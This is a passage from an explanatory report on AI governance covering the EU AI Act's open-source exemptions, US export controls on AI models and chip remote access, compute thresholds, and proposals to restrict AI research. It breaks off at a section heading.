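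The Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to a BIS statement quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but shortly before that date the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In mid-November 2026, BIS released a new rule on foreign access to AI chips that also formally rescinds the old one, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS expected the new rule to take effect on publication on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

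### Open-source exemptions in the EU

The EU's AI Act also favours openness, but its exemptions are narrower. It distinguishes an AI system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, from the general-purpose model that may be inside it.

The Act exempts AI systems released under a free and open-source licence, unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or have transparency duties. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and policing. Systems with transparency duties include chatbots that must tell users they are talking to a machine. Developers gain little from the exemption because the Act places few duties on any other system.

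The exemption for general-purpose models matters more. To qualify, a developer must use a licence that lets people obtain, use, change and pass on the model. It must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require it to publish the training data or training code, so an open-weight model can qualify without being open-source AI in the strict sense.

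A qualifying developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or give detailed information to companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it does not need to appoint a representative there. It still has to adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

None of these exemptions applies to a model that poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights. It must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

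| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Exempt open-source model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
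| Risk evaluation, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V4-Pro, 3% below the threshold of 10²⁵. The real figure could easily be above the threshold, and outsiders cannot check it precisely. The European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, so a developer cannot be sure of avoiding the duties that come with that classification by keeping training compute just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

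The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the Act treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For V4-Pro, that threshold would be about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly $6 million at nanochat's price per FLOP. Anyone who exceeds the threshold has a provider's duties only for the modification.

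The American rule's threshold of 25% of total compute also equals a third of the original compute, as the example above shows. In both cases, officials wanted to avoid regulating ordinary fine-tuning, and compute is easy to write into a rule. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk, because someone can weaken a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the compute that would make them a provider.

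This person may still have duties because of how they use the model. A company that uses it in a program for ranking job applicants must meet the requirements for high-risk systems, even if someone else trained the model. The Act's duties for users do not apply to a private individual's purely personal, non-professional activity. The people officials are least likely to notice mostly have no duties under the Act, so other laws have to deal with any harm they cause.

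### Open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a company describes a model as open to gain goodwill or lighter regulation while keeping important parts of it secret. The European exemption gives companies a reason to do this, because one that publishes weights and a short description can avoid preparing documents that would have shown regulators more about how it built the model. This is one of the forms of avoision that Yew and colleagues predicted.

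*Untangling AI Openness*, a law-review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, argues that openness is a matter of degree and applies separately to each part of an AI system, including data, code, weights, computing power, records of how the system behaves, and the people who build it. A company may share one of these and keep the rest secret. Large companies can also use openness to strengthen their position, for instance by encouraging other firms to build on their products. The article criticizes the AI Act and American policy documents for concentrating on weights.

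The exemption from documentation does little for the largest developers, because their best models usually exceed the systemic-risk threshold and get no exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only non-commercial use, or if it requires a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users, so a Llama model under one of these licences would not qualify, even though Meta calls it open source. A developer that charges for the model does not qualify either.

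A partly open release is also useful, since private use, adaptation and much research require only the weights. If developers had to publish everything, some might not publish at all.

More openness is not always better. Nobel and colleagues mention an investigation that found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in a widely used open training dataset. The dataset's openness let outsiders find the images, but it had also let other developers copy and train on them.

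These replies are a better defence of partial openness than of the exemption. People cannot read a model's training data from its weights, and the summary that the Act requires may be too general to help. If the exemption is justified because publication makes official documents unnecessary, the developer should have to publish roughly what those documents would have contained, but the Act requires less.

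### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government showed how much more it could demand from a developer that had not published its weights. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", a notice to a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give any foreign person access to them, anywhere in the world, including foreign employees at its own offices in the United States.

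Press reports traced the letter to another American company. It had told senior officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safeguards and gained access to advanced cyber capabilities, including the ability to find previously unknown software flaws.

The letter did not apply to Americans, but they lost access too. Khawam explains that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, and the company said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice. It therefore switched off both models for everyone worldwide.

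On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the restriction with a second letter, which allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention the licence requirement for Fable 5. On the same day another American developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it had given officials the partners' names.

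Lawyers disagreed about whether the Commerce Department had the power to do this. The EAR apply to exports, and Anthropic had not sent anyone its weights. Customers typed requests and received answers from a model that stayed on servers the company controlled. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider does not transfer the software's code or underlying technology. Businesses had relied on those opinions for years, and the agency still had them on its website in June.

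Members of Congress had also proposed a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS did not already have this authority. According to WilmerHale, Congress had still not passed the bill by November, when BIS extended controls to the remote use of chips.

The department cited two legal grounds. A 2018 law lets it place interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for that concern, but it found no precedent for using the section against every foreigner, including citizens of allied countries with no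 link to any intelligence service.

It is also unclear what item the June letter controlled. The Diffusion Rule had covered weights, but the letter referred to the models themselves. The 2018 law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify one. On a narrow reading, the government was worried about what these two models could produce, such as working attack code, and did not mean to claim power over AI models in general. On a broad reading, any company that serves foreign customers with an AI product, or employs foreign engineers to maintain one, might need a licence.

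An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its legal powers. A court may decide whether access counts as an export.

The department could enforce its letter only because Anthropic ran the models. If Anthropic had already published the weights, a similar letter could not have recalled them, and the company could have argued that the EAR did not cover them at all. The government therefore has the most control over closed models, even though their developers can already monitor users and close accounts. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if officials apply them at the right points.

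### The American debate about restricting open weights

By the summer of 2026, the government had barred foreigners from using two American models, while anyone could download capable Chinese ones. Some people argued that open-weight models should face restrictions too.

A law can effectively ban the release of open-weight models without mentioning them. Nobel and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of frontier models to meet safety obligations that continued after release. No developer could have met those obligations for an open-weight model once people had downloaded it. The article contrasts this with earlier disputes over open-source software, in which governments tried to restrict particular kinds of program, such as strong encryption or tools for copying DVDs, but never came close to banning open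 publication itself.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government should treat open-weight and closed models alike, reviewing open-weight models for safety and banning those that fail. One objection is that reviewing their safeguards is pointless, since users can remove them. The article replies that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, and that nobody takes this as a reason to exempt those models from review. This reply is only partly convincing, because a developer can repair the safeguards of a closed model but not those of a downloaded one.

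The more serious objection is that nobody could enforce a ban. The article quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world within minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers. Lambert and Xu also call a ban a mistake.

The strength of this objection depends on whom the ban is meant to stop. If the target is a criminal with a private copy, Peng is right that a ban would mostly hurt people who obey the law. But to keep American banks, hospitals and government offices from depending on Chinese models with hidden faults, the ban has to reach legitimate companies, which have auditors, contracts and a lot to lose, and officials know where to find them.

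The same is true of companies that host models for others. A government could require them to check their customers, keep records or stop offering a particular model, even if it could do nothing about downloads. This would affect many users of the largest open-weight models, but they could turn to hosts abroad or run smaller models on their own computers. Epoch AI found that these smaller models were six to twelve months behind the frontier in 2025. Regulating American hosts would therefore delay a determined individual's access to a given capability by months, but it would affect what businesses use for longer.

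A ban on Chinese models would also force American companies that had built products on them to switch to other models, perhaps more expensive closed ones. Researchers would need an exemption to test the banned models for the faults that worried the government. The ban would not cover equally dangerous models from other countries, including the United States.

In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models, after about two months of work. It decided not to publish the framework, but according to a leaked detail reported in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, the framework does not cover open-weight models. Tech Brew suggested that the administration might want more American open-weight models to compete with the Chinese ones. A review that discouraged American companies from publishing them would work against that aim.

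The rule that BIS released in November also mainly concerns chips and data centres, not the publication of weights. It limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad, which may affect the models they can train. By rescinding the Diffusion Rule, BIS gave up the control on closed weights that it had written in 2025.

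## Controlling computing power instead of knowledge

In November 2026 BIS dropped its control on closed weights but tightened its controls on chips. This fits the main reply to the argument against rules on developers. The reply is that AI methods are public, but using them at the frontier takes enormous amounts of compute, which governments can control because it comes from machines that somebody has to make, house and power. EleutherAI's volunteers ran into this limit in 2021, when they had code for a model the size of GPT-3 but could not get the chips to train it.

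### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, bases its case for governing compute on four properties that knowledge mostly lacks.

Compute is *detectable* when someone uses a lot of it. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The largest data centres cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need building permits and a large electricity supply. Only about 140 data centres in the world could draw more than 100 megawatts in 2023. Reading a paper on training methods leaves no comparable trace. Still, officials could miss a concealed site, and they could find a data centre without knowing what its computers are doing.

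Computing power is also *excludable*, because a chip's owner can refuse to let others use it. Nobody can do that with a published paper or program. The American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed.

Compute is *quantifiable*, too. An inspector can count chips, look up their speed and work out the largest training run they could complete in a given time. Nobody can measure a research team's knowledge this way. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields.

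Finally, a few companies control the *supply chain*. Nvidia, which designs data-centre graphics processors, had over 90% of that market when the paper came out in 2024. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a new supplier can't appear quickly. A government can therefore reach most of the world's AI chips through a few firms, whereas AI methods spread through thousands of papers, courses and code libraries.

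Sastry and colleagues rated each input to AI, and the finished model, on the four properties:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

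These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The "medium" rating for excluding people from a trained model seems to average two very different cases, closed weights and published weights.

The paper also compares compute with uranium, the kind of physical bottleneck that Kapoor and Narayanan think AI lacks. Chips do look like a bottleneck for frontier models. But every bomb needs its own uranium, while a developer needs a huge cluster only once to train a model and can then copy the weights at almost no cost. Controlling compute can therefore limit who trains the next powerful model, but it does little about models that people have already downloaded.

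This is partly why Sastry and colleagues want governments to regulate development as well as use. A single copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so it is very hard to find every computer running one. Thieves may also steal weights that a company meant to keep secret. And the harm may spread well beyond where the model is used, for example if someone designs a new pathogen with its help and shares the design.

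### Compute thresholds and the duties they trigger

Lawmakers have mostly used compute to decide which developers have extra duties. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main thresholds:

| Rule | Training compute | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | In force |
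| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Disclose safety information, report incidents, make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report the training run to the government, disclose security and risk-management practices | Revoked in January 2025 |

Compute is useful to regulators, though nobody thinks a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. A threshold also spares students and small companies, because a run at the Californian threshold would cost about $180 million at nanochat's price per FLOP.

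California's penalties are small by comparison. SB 53 fines developers up to $1 million per violation, less than 1% of the price of the smallest training run the law covers. A single fine gives a company little reason to comply, though it might still do so to protect its reputation or because it could face several penalties.

Both laws also depend on developers reporting their compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none had an independent technical way to check the figures developers report. Outside estimates are too imprecise to settle a case as close as DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

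The revoked American order partly solved this by requiring companies that rent out computing power to report very large clusters. A cluster qualified if it had a fast internal network and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at their usual 16-bit speed. Ansari thinks the order showed that governments can run such a reporting system, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to mislead officials.

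### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Companies headquartered in China could not legally buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese customers used much of those chips' computing power over the internet.

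BIS had long held that such remote use was not an export. In May 2025, however, it warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The November 2026 rule goes much further. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

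The rule applies to advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre outside the United States will give certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of chips' computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

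An H100 counts for 15,832 units of TPP, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Newer chips count for more, and only 223 of Nvidia's B300 chips would take a data centre over the limit.

Suppose a data-centre company in Norway orders 2,000 H100s from an American supplier and plans to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company:

1,000 × 15,832 = 15.8 million TPP

This is over the limit, so the supplier needs a licence for the sale. It would still need one if the customer were a Norwegian subsidiary of the Chinese company, or if an intermediary rented the chips on the Chinese company's behalf. BIS also adds together the capacity that all such customers receive, so two Chinese companies renting 500 chips each would exceed the limit. It also adds together capacity in linked data centres, which share work over a network as if they were one.

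If the Chinese company wanted only 700 chips, the total would be 11.1 million and the supplier would not need a licence under this part of the rule. If the Norwegian company later agreed to rent it 300 more, the rule would treat this change of use as a transfer, and somebody would have to get permission for it, even though the chips would never leave the building. WilmerHale points out that this duty can fall on a data-centre operator that had no part in importing the chips.

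A supplier cannot avoid the duty by asking no questions. In American export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it lacked knowledge, the supplier has to obtain the data centre's records of its checks on its customers, which must cover who directly or indirectly owns each one. If the data centre refuses or can't supply enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. A foreign operator that wants American chips therefore has a commercial reason to keep good records.

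These checks matter more because the limit is low. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 95 servers needed to pass the limit draw about one megawatt. Data centres that officials can recognise from outside draw far more than that, so BIS has to depend on business records.

A data centre may exceed the limit if it provides the capacity only for a commercial recommender system, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, and the supplier reports this to BIS. The exception does not cover systems that generate new content. The rule also does not apply to chips inside the United States, because they have not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre in the United States.

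Under a separate part of the rule, suppliers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that somebody will pass them on to prohibited users. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports, but the limit on remote access still applies to them. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

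According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Data centres that already provided this much computing power to the companies covered have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Some shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old rules. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

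Lawyers question whether BIS has the power to do all this without the Remote Access Security Act, a bill the agency had supported, as WilmerHale notes. BIS also claims that a 2023 rule already required a licence when a Chinese company had remote use of more than half the computing power of a data centre's chips. It has invited companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls that claim and similar ones about past deals contestable. If a court agreed, BIS might lose its power over chip rentals but keep its older power over chip sales.

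### What 750 H100s can train

The limit applies to the rate of computing, while compute thresholds apply to the total amount, so a customer under the limit can still train a large model by taking longer. The time needed depends on the chips' actual speed.

TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it calculates with. Developers commonly train with 16-bit values. For an H100, the peak speed is therefore:

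15,832 / 16 ≈ 990 trillion FLOP per second

Chips in a training run fall well short of their peak because they spend time waiting for data and for one another. Assume that they average 40% of it, that they run day and night without a failure, and that the developer uses all 750 for a single model:

750 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.97 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second

Dividing the size of the training run by this rate gives the time:

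- **10²⁴ FLOP:** about 3.4 million seconds, or 39 days
- **10²⁵ FLOP:** about 34 million seconds, or 390 days

The runs would take 52 and 520 days at 30% of peak speed, and 31 and 312 days at 50%. An H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit values, so a developer who could do the whole run that way would halve these times. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, would take more than ten years under the original assumptions.

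The limit therefore still allows Chinese companies to do serious work on rented chips. A company could train a model with a tenth of the EU's threshold compute in under six weeks. A training run as large as V4-Pro's would take a little over a year, by which time the model would be well behind its competitors. A leading laboratory also needs chips for experiments before the final run and for serving customers afterwards. The limit is more likely to delay such a laboratory than to stop it, particularly if it has its own chips in China.

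The limit could affect open-weight models more than any rule on publication has, because several of the best ones come from Chinese companies. If those companies have less computing power, they may publish weaker models or publish them later, and people who rely on downloads would have to wait longer for better ones.

### Efficiency gains and reasoning at run time

Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the models it was meant for. Suppose lawmakers choose 10²⁵ FLOP because a dangerous capability first appears at that level. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 a year, near the low end of the estimates, a developer can reach the same capability three years later with 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. If it falls by a factor of 10 a year, the developer needs only 10²² FLOP.

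A government could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but it would soon be regulating thousands of small companies and university groups, as Hanson warned. Inspectors could not find them by looking for large buildings.

Other critics want to raise the European threshold. The compute used in leading training runs doubled about every six months for more than a decade, so a growing number of models pass 10²⁵ FLOP while being far behind the frontier. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it regularly. The AI Act lets the European Commission change the threshold but contains no formula for doing so.

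The two proposals address different concerns. A threshold meant to cover the most advanced developers should rise as the frontier advances, while one meant to cover a fixed capability has to fall as that capability takes less compute to reach. At some point the falling threshold will be too low to enforce, so compute thresholds can give other defences time to develop but cannot replace them.

Some dangerous models may not need much compute. Executive Order 14110 tried to account for this by setting a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but that was still about a thousand times the compute used to train the protein model AlphaFold. Sastry and colleagues accept that governments need other policies for such specialised models.

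Developers can also get better results by using more compute after training, as they do with models that reason at length. A smaller model can sometimes match a larger one if it produces many candidate answers and selects the best. A threshold that counts only training compute may therefore underestimate what a model can do for a user willing to pay for long answers.

Running models already took up most AI compute before such reasoning became common. According to Sastry and colleagues, Google estimated that running models accounted for 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021, and Amazon's cloud business put the share of its own workload at 90%.

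The shift is a bigger problem for thresholds than for controls on chips. A company that serves millions of people needs many chips to run its models, and the November rule limits access to chips for both training and running models. But a single user may need only one gaming card, and no government proposes to license those cards individually.

### Smuggling and inconsistent policy

Controls on chips also fail if restricted buyers can still get the chips. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that claims of black-market sales persist, and that B300 chips recently turned up in a data centre that state-owned China Telecom was using. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips.

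These reports suggest that some chips get past the controls, but they don't establish how many. A few hundred smuggled chips would be enough for useful research or for training a medium-sized model. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands, along with fast networking equipment, spare parts and engineers. Smuggling chips in those quantities carries a greater risk of being caught at each step. Small-scale smuggling therefore undermines a policy aimed at frontier training less than one meant to keep a country from having any advanced chips.

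The American government has threatened to impose import restrictions and new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion. Some governments in the region have begun to collect information themselves. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose how many graphics processors they import and how much power they use, according to The Vanguard USA.

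American policy has not been consistent either. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips directly to China. BIS had presumed it would refuse such applications, but now considers each one on its merits. The conditions published in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount shipped to US customers, and require the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users. Ten months later the government restricted renting chips in third countries. A Chinese company might therefore get permission to buy some chips for use at home while its suppliers abroad need a licence to rent it others. Both policies rely on the concentrated supply chain, but a government that keeps changing whom it will supply will find it harder to get other countries to cooperate.

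Controls also encourage the countries they target to build their own supply chains. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of governing compute. If China can eventually make enough competitive chips, the United States will lose much of its ability to exclude Chinese developers, although the Chinese government would gain that ability.

### Training across many sites

Large training runs are easy to detect partly because developers have usually put all the chips in one place. New training methods need less communication between chips, so developers can spread the work over greater distances. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse.

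In *distributed* training, one organisation coordinates several distant data centres. Leading companies already do this, partly because it is hard to get enough electricity at a single site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. This makes it only slightly harder for regulators to enforce rules, because they know who these companies are.

*Decentralised* training uses chips that many people or groups contribute, with no central organisation in charge. No project had fully achieved this by 2025, but several start-ups were trying and had raised about $145 million between them. They had trained models of around 10 billion weights with chips on different continents. These models did worse on tests than others of similar size, though the projects aimed mainly to show that such training was possible.

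Kryś and colleagues have four main concerns about how these methods could affect regulation. A developer could divide a run among several providers so that none of them sees its full size, which would make thresholds harder to enforce. Officials who look for large sites would be less likely to notice the project. If nobody is in charge, a government would have nobody to order to halt a dangerous model. And people outside the large companies could train their own capable models, which would matter most if those companies stopped publishing weights.

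In a 2026 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Rahman concluded from a simulation that a well-funded developer could evade some compute thresholds by spreading out its training, but that the cost would rise steeply with scale.

Decentralised training also has attractions. Hospitals or companies could contribute to a model without sharing their private data, and control over AI might be less concentrated. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised training is good overall, but they expect compute to remain important because spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs. The largest companies can also adopt any useful new method, and they have more chips to use it with. Export controls would therefore still limit what a developer could train, even if inspectors could no longer find the training run.

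### Registration, chip tracking and whistleblowers

To make evasion harder, Rahman recommends that governments require owners to register clusters above a certain size, in addition to regulating large models. Officials who rely on a training threshold learn about a training run only if the developer reports it. With a hardware register, they would know who could carry out such a run and could ask how those owners are using their chips. Failing to register a cluster would also be a violation in itself, so prosecutors would not have to prove what the owner had trained.

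It is difficult to decide how large a computing cluster must be before it has to be registered. Registering only giant clusters adds little to what satellite pictures already show, but a low threshold takes in universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses. MIRI's draft international agreement would set the threshold far below the size of a frontier cluster. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, because monitoring it would threaten people's privacy, and they warn that control over compute could put too much power in a few hands.

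Sastry and colleagues suggest tracking AI chips from the factory onwards in an international register. A few manufacturers make nearly all of these chips, so they could make the first entries. Each later sale would be added, and inspectors could check whether the chips were where the register placed them. The November rule introduces a modest version of this through reporting. For exempt sales to the five newly restricted countries, the monthly reports must name the parties, their parent companies and the final destination, and give the chips' model, quantity and TPP, according to National Law Review (2026). BIS will know where those chips were supposed to go, but it will need inspections to learn whether they stayed there.

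Whistleblowers could reveal information that isn't in records. A secret project as large as DeepSeek's would involve many researchers, as well as suppliers, electricians and accountants. Any of them might talk, particularly if the law protected or rewarded them. Rahman also proposes forensic accounting, in which investigators look for payments that don't match a company's declared business. Both methods work better against a company than against a government that runs the project itself and can punish people who speak out.

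Companies that rent out chips already hold much of the information regulators would want. Their billing records show how many chips a customer used, for how long, and how the chips were connected. Ansari rates these records as usable now and mandatory identity checks as feasible soon. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. It was right 95% of the time in one set of tests, but nobody has properly tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Billing records also cover only one provider at a time and leave out companies that own their chips.

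Meters built into the chips could fill that gap by counting operations wherever a chip was running. H100s already have counters that engineers use to find faults, but these were not designed to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread as owners replaced their chips. The total is five and a half to eight years, and Ansari warns that chip production may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer than that.

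## Restricting AI research and its publication

As long as researchers keep finding and sharing more efficient methods, models will keep improving even if everyone obeys a limit on compute. Some people who want to halt the most dangerous AI development would therefore restrict research too, which means trying to control knowledge as well as compute.

### Why a fixed compute limit wears away

The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI, whose researchers fear that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity if companies build it soon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would ban large training runs and some kinds of AI research. They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but don't think limits on compute can last without it.

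They assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. Suppose that governments ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and ignore those below 10²², which are a hundred times smaller. The small runs catch up when:

3ᵗ = 100

t = ln(100) / ln(3) ≈ 4.2 years

After about four years, an unmonitored training run could match the largest run that was legal at the start. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, this would take only two years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

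Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Officials can anticipate a steady trend and adjust their limits, but they may get no warning of a jump. Researchers might even find an approach other than deep learning that needs little hardware, which would make chip controls almost useless.

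The four-year figure may be too pessimistic for small clusters, because the largest known efficiency gains appear mainly at large scale. However, a new approach could work well on a few chips from the start.

### Nuclear secrets and encryption

Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made all information about building or using atomic weapons secret unless officials decided otherwise. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

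In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its writer had pieced the design together without access to classified documents. The government persuaded a federal judge to block the article, but a newspaper then printed a letter containing similar information, so the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the "born secret" rule violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

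The government lost control of the design, but few countries have built hydrogen bombs since. A country also needs nuclear material, factories and the practical skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi described. Secrecy was one obstacle among several, and it's hard to say how much it limited the bombs' spread.

Encryption had no such physical obstacles. Until 1996 the United States treated it as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle, but the State Department refused him permission to release either the source code or the paper explaining it. He sued, and a district court ruled that both were speech and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional restraint on them, according to the law and security publication Lawfare.

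An appeals court agreed in 1999, but then withdrew its opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the court reached a new decision. Bernstein's victory is therefore a weaker precedent than people often suppose, although the restrictions he challenged largely disappeared. By then companies needed strong encryption for online business, and programmers in other countries could write it themselves.

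AI resembles encryption more than nuclear weapons in that the knowledge has large commercial uses and many people outside government can rediscover it. AI differs from encryption mainly in its need for compute, which matters less as methods improve.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

Researchers can also hold back their own work, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. According to its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it released a version with 355 million weights in May and two larger ones later, after finding "minimal evidence of misuse" and consulting outside partners.

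It is unclear whether delaying GPT-2's full release achieved anything. There was little known misuse, perhaps because the early versions were too weak, because the model was never very dangerous, or because nobody was in a position to notice. Other people were copying the model before OpenAI had finished releasing it. Toby Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, stresses that staged release depends on coordination. OpenAI could decide when to publish its own weights, but it had no control over whether Google lent computing power to students trying to reproduce them.

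A developer may also lose control of a model by accident. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through its own servers. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The paper notes that useful research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Shevlane argues that much of the resistance to withholding research comes from the way scientists work. AI researchers build their careers on papers at a few large conferences, and their colleagues expect them to post their code so that others can check the results. A trained model is both a scientific result and a working tool, so sharing it for checking also distributes the tool. Shevlane found that attempts to change these practices between 2019 and 2021 had only minor success. They included ethics requirements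 for conference papers and OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 through a service it controlled.

Since then the leading companies have published far less about their methods, but for commercial reasons. This has probably kept more AI knowledge out of public view than any safety policy has. But the companies choose what to withhold, and they may publish a dangerous method if keeping it secret gives them no advantage.

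### When publication helps defenders

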